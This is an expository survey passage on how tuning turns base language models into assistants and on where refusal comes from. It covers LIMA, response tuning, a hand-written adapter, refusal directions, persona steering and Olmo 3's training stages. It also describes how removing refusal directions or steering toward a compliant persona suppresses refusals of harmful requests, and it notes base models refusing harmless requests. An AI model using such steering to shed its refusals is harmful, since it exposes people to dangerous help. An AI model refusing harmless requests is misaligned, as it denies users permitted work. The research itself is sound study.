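Training can also make a model stop too early. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied models that describe images. The language part of these models can write long texts, but after training on short captions, the models write only about ten words. The researchers had each model write captions, then trained it to make the end token less probable where it had stopped, without showing it any longer captions. On a test set of detailed captions, the captions from one model, PaliGemma, grew from 10 to 21 words. They covered more of what was in the images, and their coherence, which GPT-4 rated on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 3.59 to 3.25.

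Blocking the end token while the original model ran produced 33 words, but coherence fell to 1.89. Evidently, gradual training enabled the model to add suitable content, whereas blocking forced it to continue without any. The longer captions from the trained models also mentioned more objects that weren't in the image. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva cite the opposite problem in image models tuned on long captions, which often keep writing after covering everything relevant.

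## How small a change makes a base model answer and stop

Lowering one token's probability was enough to make an image model write longer captions, and making a base model answer requests may take little more. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, when other developers were using tens of thousands or even millions.

### A thousand examples

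LIMA took 750 of its examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Each message ended in a new end-of-turn token, because the existing end-of-text token might have acquired another meaning in pretraining.

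Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other tuned models on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In a test with a smaller model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the answers' score by half a point on a six-point scale.

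Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Their tests of live conversation seemed to fit the hypothesis too. LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when its examples included no dialogues. After the team added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, it failed on 1 of 46.

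LIMA was compared only with other tuned models, so the comparison shows that tuning needs few examples but doesn't show what the model learns from them. The model might learn what an answer looks like, how to match an answer to a request, or both.

### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues separated the two by response tuning, which leaves the instruction blank in every training example. The loss is

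−log p(response | empty instruction),

so the model sees 1,030 good answers (LIMA's examples and the dialogues) but never learns which request each one belongs to. This is the answers-only model that won 43.3% of its comparisons with an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, where 50% would mean equal quality and the base model won 2.4%.

An answer that begins by restating the question reveals the request. GPT-4 found 99 such answers in the data and rewrote them without the restatement. In a test on OLMo-7B, a second base model, this barely changed the win rate, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

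The base model must therefore already have had some ability to match answers to requests. To measure it, the team took pairs of unrelated examples and checked how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ is a good answer to the other instruction. They call this the response ranking capability. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. The base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%, while OLMo-7B scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities whatever the request, so differences in length probably caused many of the failures.

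A model can rank answers well without ever writing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a log-probability of −200, an equally long biography of Newton −300, and a request for a cake recipe −10. The recipe easily beats the biography, but the model will write the second request. The effect of response tuning is easier to see if the log-probability of a response y to an instruction x is split in two:

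log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log [p(y | x) / p(y)].

Here p(y) is the probability of the response when the instruction is blank. The first term measures how likely the text is as a reply to anything, and the second measures how much more likely this particular request makes it. Response tuning trains only the first term directly. The second comes from pretraining and evidently survives well enough for the recipe to remain more likely than the biography.

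An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran the same kind of experiment on four newer base models and had people judge the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of acceptable answers was:

| Training data | Answers only | Instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5% | 5% |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 87% | 93% |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 97% | 99% |

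People who compared the two tuned versions called 72–82% of the pairs a tie. In most of the other pairs they preferred the instruction-tuned version, often because its format suited the request better. A GPT-4 judge that had to pick a winner chose the answers-only version about 40% of the time, close to Hewitt and colleagues' figure. A win rate near 40% can therefore mean that most answers are about equally good.

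The training text doesn't even have to consist of answers. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. The model's score for answering ordinary requests rose from 2.12 to 3.24 out of 5, compared with 3.70 after training on LIMA's answers. However, the rewritten passages already sounded like an assistant.

A harder test is whether a model can learn from answers alone when to give a particular kind of answer. The team mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 Alpaca answers, without the harmful requests that had prompted the refusals. Gemma-2-9B then refused 88% of harmful requests on average, compared with 92% when training included the requests and 42% with no added refusals. Mistral-7B refused only 49% after training on answers alone, compared with 89% when training included the requests. Refusals often name what they are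 refusing, such as violence towards animals, which gives the model something to match with a request, but this helped Mistral much less.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next removed that variety by fine-tuning base models on requests and answers from one narrow task. They then compared these models with the model tuned on LIMA, using general requests.

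| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles still wrote an ordinary explanation when asked how the US states got their names. Some answers did show traces of the training task. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and the mathematics model often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how its training data marked the final result. The mathematics model kept fully to its training style only when a request closely resembled a school problem.

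The chess-tuned models were the exception, replying to almost every request with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games open in so few ways. Training can make the first move nearly certain whatever the request. After "1. e4" the only sensible continuation is more chess, whereas the hyphen that opens a recipe could begin almost any list.

A developer who tunes a base model for one task may therefore end up with a general chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test the tuned model for safety as they would any general chatbot.

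### Three rules and no training

If such different kinds of training all produce answers, the change they have in common might be simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. Their adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and multiplies its next-token distribution by a second one calculated from three rules:

p_adapted(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x).

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into p_rules. In effect, each base probability is multiplied by e raised to the token's score and then rescaled.

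| Rule | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the end token slowly | End-of-text token | 15 × (tokens in the response) / 250 |
| Change 15 words | Left angle bracket (with or without a space before it), vertical bar | −4 |
| | "I" (with or without a space before it) | −5 |
| | "We", "What" | −3 |
| | " should" | −6 |
| | Exclamation mark, line break, and five symbols or spaces used in lists and headings | +1 |
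| Penalise repetition | Any token already used | −1.5 |

The brackets and the bar are parts of the chat tags, which a base model tends to copy. The scores for "I", "We" and "should" are low because the base model often used these words to turn down requests it had no reason to refuse. Unlike the team's description, its published code gives "What" a score of −5 and counts the words of the user's request as already used, so it also discourages the model from repeating the question.

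Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the user asks for the capital of France and the base model is choosing among three first words. The scores are those in the table, leaving out the repetition penalty:

| First word | Base probability | Score | e^score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 0.50 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| "I" | 0.30 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
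| "The" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.88 |

The products add up to 0.227, and dividing each one by that sum gives the last column. Before this change, the model was most likely to ask another question. Now it will almost certainly begin with "The", after which "capital of France is Paris" is a likely continuation. The rules contain no information about France or about answering questions.

Stopping works differently because the end token's score grows with the length of the response. The next table compares two positions. The base model gives the end token a probability of 0.05 where the text could end, and one in a million in the middle of a sentence. All other scores are 0.

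| Tokens written | Score of the end token | e^score | Where the text could end | Mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 403 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 12 | 163,000 | 0.9999 | 0.14 |

After a hundred tokens, the model will probably stop at the next suitable place, as determined by the base model's own probabilities. But the rule has almost no effect at eight tokens, so the model would probably keep writing after "The capital of France is Paris." Unlike a tuned model, which stops because its answer is complete, a model with the adapter stops mostly because its answer is long. According to a comment in the code, every response ended before 250 tokens.

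With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about as many as after training on mathematics problems. Without the rule for the end token it won 10.4%, without the repetition penalty 14.3%, and without the word changes 16.3%. The end-token rule therefore mattered most, at least when the other two were in place. The base model's low win rate was probably due in large part to text that continued after an answer or never reached one.

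### What the rules don't settle

Lin and colleagues found that a base model would already choose most of a tuned model's tokens, but the remaining changes may not be simple. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that picks the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Identifying the other 5% and finding better moves could take most of the strong engine's skill. The adapter is better evidence that the changes are simple, because its rules can be written down in full and contain no information about what an answer should say.

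The rules also recover only part of the effect. A win rate of 24.4% is far from parity, and the opponent was a small model tuned on 1,030 examples, not a commercial assistant. The team published three of the adapter's answers, not selected for quality, and judged that only one, about the rules of kickball, answered the question well. The team had also adjusted the scores by hand on a separate set of 56 requests, so the rules contain some information about what good answers look like. The experiment makes it plausible that a simple change gets a base model to start answering, but the rest of the gap could still be complicated.

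The base model's pretraining data might also have included instructions. Meta hasn't ruled this out for Llama 2, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated their training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data. The results were similar, and An and colleagues also got a 37% win rate from response tuning on an OLMo model. But OLMo's data did include ordinary web pages with questions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues also report the three-rule adapter only for Llama.

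Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books. They tuned one version on 1,000 examples, as in LIMA. Claude Opus wrote the instructions, but the answers came from the old texts and used only words from the source passage and a short list of function words. The tuned models performed about as well as other historical models tuned with help from modern ones. This suggests that a base model doesn't need to have seen chatbots for this kind of tuning to work, although this model's books did include catechisms and other dialogues.

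A similar project, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, tuned a model of pre-1931 text on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. It then used preference tuning with a language model as judge, which reintroduced modern influence. The pretraining data may also have contained some later text, since Luo and colleagues note that the model could name the US president in 1936.

*FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into instructions and answers and pretrains on about 300 billion tokens of them. A base model trained this way learns to answer throughout pretraining, so getting it to answer with a small change would reveal little about what models learn from plain text.

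### How superficial is tuning?

"Superficial" can mean that tuning needs little data, that it changes few numbers, or that it adds no new abilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the first two on one scale by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model's weights θ, as

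C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ },

which is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance using the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the team searched for short programs that work, and each one gives an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Olmo3-7B's base version needed a much longer program, about 3 megabytes, to reach its best score of 68.5% on following instructions with checkable conditions, such as a required format. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought almost no further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and post-training shortens the program needed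 to reach it. However, Olmo's post-training had included the training data for these tasks, which could account for part of that reduction.

Very small changes inside the network can work too. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes training one steering vector for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base while leaving the model's weights frozen. The vectors had 92,000 numbers in total, or 276,000 in a version with three per layer, compared with the model's 4 billion. On a short test judged by a model, the best versions came close to the tuned Qwen. Their weakest point was still ending a turn, and one of the better versions typically lasted six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages. Qwen's pretraining probably contained instruction data, so this is a favourable case.

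There is also evidence that tuning can improve answers without improving the ability behind them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models could track objects that move around in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores by as much as 52.4 percentage points when the test used questions. Tuning did not improve scores on an implicit test of the same skill, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

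The case against the hypothesis is strongest for harder tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 examples in LIMA's style with 1,000 examples of a particular task, either mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task examples gave much better results, so learning the style of an assistant was not enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis need only predict good performance from little information, not top performance from a few examples. This version is easier to defend, but it is a weaker claim than the one in LIMA.

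Training a model to follow precise instructions also seems to take more data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that small, carefully selected sets of examples helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on tests where a program checked conditions such as length and required keywords. LIMA's judges compared overall quality and might not have noticed when an answer exceeded a word limit.

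Whether tuning adds abilities may depend more on the examples than on the method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can make behaviours already within the model's reach more likely or, if the demonstrations are good enough, teach it behaviours it would not have produced by itself. LIMA's forum answers would mostly have the first effect.

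Tuning can change a model's early layers even when it adds no knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used probes to compare what models represent with what they answer. Asked whether a negated statement was true, several base models answered badly, although probes could read the correct answer from every model's internal activity almost perfectly. Post-training largely fixed this. But when models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made their answers worse, even though the probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In the two models with a saved copy from each stage of training, this decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and swapping layers between the copies traced it to the early layers. Tuning had mostly preserved the information but changed how the network turned it into an answer. That change began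 long before the last layers, where a simple adjustment of word probabilities like the three-rule adapter would act.

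## Refusal before and after tuning

Refusal may also draw on something that base models already have. Researchers have commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only from the example refusals used in tuning, since base models are trained to predict text from the web. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 analysis of refusal in tuned models underlies much of the later work, wrote that refusal develops "exclusively during fine-tuning".

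### A hundred harmful requests

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this assumption in *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 forum post. They compared three base models with chat models tuned from them. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is called Vicuna. Every model received the same 100 harmful requests and generated the most probable token at each step. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

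On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. A model that refused at random would refuse both kinds of request equally often, so the content of the request clearly affected whether the base models refused.

The team didn't give the base models each request on its own, but put it in a short dialogue that ended with a label for the assistant. Qwen's base model worked with the chat template of its tuned version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense in the official template, so the team changed the role name from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA, they used plain labels and left out Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, to avoid giving the base model too many hints. The 48% therefore applies to base models already prompted to respond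 as assistants. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

Counting opening phrases also misses refusals worded differently and counts apologies for not understanding the request. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a refusal rate can mislead. Before fine-tuning, the model had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but a judge model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The model had often failed to engage with the request, and it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Such a general failure is unlikely in Kissane and colleagues' base models, which had a refusal rate of only 3% on harmless requests, and the team also read outputs as a check.

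### The refusal direction

A base model and its chat version could both refuse and yet do so by different internal means. To compare them, the team used a method from Arditi and colleagues. Let h(x) be the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at a chosen point while it processes request x. The refusal direction is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

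r = (1/n) · Σ h(harmful request) − (1/m) · Σ h(harmless request),

where n and m are the numbers of requests of each kind. With two numbers instead of thousands, and invented values, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction is then (4, 0). Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being requests in English, cancels out.

Researchers can add this direction to a network's activity or remove it, as Maczan did with the disclaimer direction. Adding it makes tuned models refuse more often, even when requests are harmless, and removing it makes them refuse less often.

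Kissane and colleagues calculated one direction from each base model and one from each chat model, then tested both on the base models. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and begin to refuse harmless ones. Removing either direction from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma largely stopped their refusals. They concluded that pretraining had already built the refusal mechanism in these two models and that tuning strengthened it.

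The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading for a base model because the formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones. In a tuned model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, the two comparisons are almost the same. In a base model that refuses half of the harmful requests or fewer, the direction may reflect the topic more than refusal.

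### Where a base model could have learned to refuse

Many refusals by the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models read like a chatbot's. The models may have learned them from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, since both came out after ChatGPT, whose answers spread across the web following its release in November 2022.

Commenters under the post also doubted that these were base models in the usual sense. The technical report on Qwen2, the next generation, says that its pretraining data include instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found that pretrained Qwen models refuse some requests, and they suspect that these models had been through at least part of an alignment process. (Some developers add refusals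 to pretraining openly, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which turned harmful web pages into dialogues where an assistant declines.)

Filtering pretraining data could also make refusal more likely, even if no one adds refusals. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. As an invented example, suppose a dataset contains 100 documents, each with a harmful request, and that 10 of the requests are followed by a refusal, 60 by a compliant answer and 30 by something else. A model trained on this dataset should give refusal a probability of 0.10. If a filter removes 55 of the documents with compliant answers, 45 documents remain, and the probability should rise to 10/45, or about 0.22, for a model trained on them.

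The simplest explanation for a base model's refusals is that it learned them from text in which people refuse things. A member of the team later guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. A base model trained on enough of them could decline a request even with no chatbot text in its training data.

Older base models help to separate these explanations:

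| Base model | Pretraining data | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Not public, possibly with instruction data | Often like a chatbot's |
| Gemma 2 9B | Filtered for unsafe text | Often like a chatbot's |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Web text from before ChatGPT | About half, short and blunt |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile, a public collection from 2020 | 13%, according to a forum comment |

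Chatbot transcripts can't explain LLaMA 1's refusals, because all of its web data predate ChatGPT. But its refusals differed from the newer models'. They were often short and blunt, while Vicuna wrote long, moralising explanations. When the team added the base model's own refusal direction on harmless requests, the model often gave what they called an "incompetent refusal", saying that it did not understand or could not help. Removing the direction barely changed how often the base model refused, so its refusals may not depend on a single direction.

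LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model and sometimes only repeated the request, so the contrast might come from its lower ability rather than its cleaner data. Still, the simplest reading is that a model can learn crude refusals from ordinary text, and that Qwen and Gemma learned polished ones from newer pretraining data. A commenter who first attributed the refusals to filtering dropped that view because of LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT's output together explained much of the eloquence of newer base models.

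The figure for Pythia comes from a comment under the same post, with no matching test on harmless requests. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense when the prompt used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. It refused all of them when Vicuna's two-sentence system prompt was added at the start, though many of these refusals were incompetent. Another commenter searched the Pile and found no refusals of this type. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Pythia copied them from people, because a model can combine what it has learned about polite apologies and about crime into a sentence that no document contains.

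Refusing for lack of knowledge may be closer to refusing on principle than it looks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety and found that they share an internal commitment to refuse, which the network then makes specific to one kind or the other. If base models have something similar, they could have learned part of what they need to refuse on principle from all the people online who say they don't know how to do something.

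### A direction that carries over one way

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* but reached a different conclusion about what tuning does. In their main test, they gave three versions of Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counted refusals by their opening phrases. The base model refused 21% of the harmful requests, a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and Meta's own tuned model refused 98%. None refused more than 1% of the harmless requests.

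Two developers separately tuned the last two models from the same Meta base model. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the version that scored 99%, as part of its Tülu 3 project, and Meta tuned the other with its own data and methods. Each developer raised refusal from about a fifth of requests to nearly all of them. Because neither model was built from the other, the difference between their scores doesn't show that refusal fell at a later stage of training.

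Kissane and colleagues had mostly moved refusal directions from chat models to base models. Du and colleagues also moved them from base models to chat models. The table shows how often each chat model refused harmless requests when the researchers added its own refusal direction or its base model's.

| Model | Nothing added | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1% | 59% | 59% (the same direction) |
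| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's tuned version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. Llama's base and tuned directions were also geometrically dissimilar. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction instead of just making it stronger. By contrast, the same method showed that a direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in all three versions of Llama. The base model's truth direction could flip a tuned model's verdict about as well as the tuned model's own.

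Two of the five rows fit this conclusion less well. The Tülu model responded strongly to the base direction, even more strongly than the base model did. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may have left it especially prone to refusing. They count Qwen as a failed transfer, but removing the base direction from Qwen's chat model lowered its refusals nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction. Qwen may instead be a case of amplification, which would make sense if its pretraining data contained instructions.

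### Amplified or newly built?

A little algebra shows what pure amplification would look like. Suppose that a harmful topic adds a vector t to the network's activity, that refusing adds a vector a, and that tuning changes nothing except how often the model refuses. The refusal direction is then

r = t + (share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused) · a.

For Llama's base model this is t + 0.20a, and for Meta's tuned model it is t + 0.98a. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If t and a are at right angles, the cosine between these two sums is at least 0.75, whatever the lengths of t and a, but Du and colleagues found a very low cosine.

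So under these simple assumptions, more frequent refusal can't by itself explain the difference in Llama. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. They prompted the base model with plain labels and the tuned models with their own templates, and they took Llama's directions from different points in the prompt. The different points can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer also failed in Gemma, where they used matching points for both versions.

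Olmo 3 7B provides better evidence because its developers publish copies from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of 0.155 between the model's refusal directions before and after post-training. The cosine for comparable random directions rarely exceeded 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor of the tuned direction. Across 13 copies from late in pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form without moving toward the tuned direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

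Reblitz-Richardson found a small set of directions in Olmo that separate morally loaded stories from neutral ones. Early in pretraining, these directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their final pretrained form, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages didn't move them further. Olmo had therefore learned to represent moral content before any tuning, whereas most of the signal that triggers its refusals appeared only during tuning.

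The new signal also seems to be narrow. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of Olmo's internal activity related to morality between 42 matched pairs of requests and checked whether its responses changed accordingly. Olmo's refusals depended mainly on one part, which marks a request as harmful, while its moral judgements depended on much of this activity. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to use broader moral content when refusing, so the finding may not hold for other models.

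If the tuned direction is mostly new, the way fine-tuning works may explain why it still makes base models refuse. Training on a refusal that begins "I'm sorry" changes the network's activity in whatever way makes those words more probable, and at the start of tuning the base model's later layers turn that activity into words. Training would therefore tend to find a direction that the base model can already convert into a refusal, even if harmful requests had rarely pushed its activity that way. Conversely, a tuned model's refusals need not depend on whatever distinguishes harmful requests inside the base model.

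*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers some support for the first half of this account. In the tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small model, a training step on the opening token of a refusal moved the network's activity roughly along the refusal direction, while a step on other text moved it the opposite way. The base version rarely refused, and the refusal direction calculated from it barely affected its refusals. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model had a direction that did affect them. Labunets also found that the refusal mechanism is more concentrated, and so more fragile, when the refusals in the training data all begin with the same few words.

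On this account, Kissane and colleagues were right that base models can refuse, because the ability to write a refusal comes from pretraining. Du and colleagues were also right that tuning adds something new. In most of the models tested, tuning seems to have built much of the link between a harmful request and a refusal, with Qwen the most likely exception.

### Refusal and the assistant persona

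A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* remarked that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" is much less scrupulous than an "assistant". This would follow from the persona selection model, which treats refusal as something the character does. That view would also explain Pythia's jump from 13% to 100%, because Vicuna's system prompt only describes a polite, helpful assistant, with no reference to harm. Tuning gives a model a default character, but its refusals might still depend on it keeping that character.

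Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this on two small tuned models by steering them towards a compliant persona. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 69% to 32%. However, only 42% of the steered Llama's outputs complied, while 56% were incoherent or only partly answered the request.

The compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not just the refusal direction with its sign reversed. When Zhong and Li removed the compliant persona again at a late layer, Llama's refusal rate returned to 97%, but removing a random direction changed nothing. They conclude that the steered network still produced the internal signal to refuse and that the persona determined whether the signal affected the output.

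Refusing and acting as the default assistant character are separate inside the network. In both models, the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis. The axis still matters for safety. Lu and colleagues found that moving a model away from its Assistant end made it more vulnerable to prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers. Keeping activity within its normal range along the axis reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable.

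An ordinary prompt can have a similar effect without any steering. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) used language models as subjects in classic psychology experiments and found that giving a model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals compared with giving it none. The researchers didn't test a persona that was only a name, so it is unclear whether the personality traits mattered or whether any assigned identity would have the same effect.

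A base model doesn't have even this default. It has to infer who is speaking from each prompt, and an assistant, a henchman and a forum poster who doesn't know the answer refuse different things for different reasons.

### Ability without a policy

To refuse consistently, a model has to recognise which requests to decline, decline them however they are worded, and still answer harmless ones. Base models have much of what this requires. An and colleagues' response tuning taught models to refuse many harmful requests from sample refusals alone. Prompting had a comparable effect. When they removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept only the answers, one of them a refusal, base Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored about as well as with the full prompt, including on safety. The prompt still contained URIAL's general rules about harmful requests, and the sample refusal explained what it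 was declining, but the models had to recognise for themselves which new requests to refuse.

But recognising harm doesn't make a model refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 cases in which researchers had trained a tuned model further on harmless data. In 84 of them, the model's compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, although the network's activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

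Base models also sometimes refuse harmless requests. Llama-2-7B did so often enough that Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules had to discourage refusals. Kissane and colleagues found a low refusal rate on harmless requests in their test, which suggests that the behaviour is inconsistent across base models and prompts.

More pretraining on ordinary text would not necessarily make a base model refuse consistently. When asked a dangerous question online, some people refuse, others answer, and others change the subject. A base model that refuses 21% of the time may be predicting those documents correctly, just as a model that rarely stops after an answer is predicting quiz pages correctly. For a consistent policy, someone has to decide what the model should refuse and train it accordingly.

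Teaching a model to follow instructions does not teach it to refuse harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a tuned model that answers ordinary requests well, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Olmo 3 7B's developers did train it for safety, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers on one test fell from 39.0% for the base version to 3.9% for the final instruction-tuned version.

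## Which training stage supplies which behaviour

The fall in Olmo 3 7B's unsafe answers was measured across all of post-training, so it can't show which stage was responsible. To find out, researchers need a copy of the model from after each stage and the data used in that stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both for Olmo 3.

### From InstructGPT to Olmo 3

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it fine-tuned on example answers before applying reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls instruction tuning followed by preference tuning the standard recipe of early post-training, and says that most developers who succeeded with it revealed too little about their data. Ai2 released the data and code for its own Tülu 3 and reported what had failed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports notable gains in Ai2's next models, OLMo 2, from a final stage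 of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two lines of tuned models, each in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. These are the stages for Instruct 7B:

| Stage | Data | What training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers and similar sources | The next token |
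| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code, questions and instructions | The next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents | The next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million requests with example answers | The example answer |
| Preference tuning | 260,000 pairs of answers | The better answer, relative to the worse one |
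| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 requests | Answers that score well |

The loss mask first matters in supervised fine-tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of OLMo 2 1B and computed the supervised fine-tuning loss only on the assistant's tokens.

For preference tuning, Ai2 mostly relied on a difference in ability between two models. Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer of a pair and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged four answers, two of them from weak models, and Ai2 kept the best and the worst. Training then maximises

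log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log[π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) · log[π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ),

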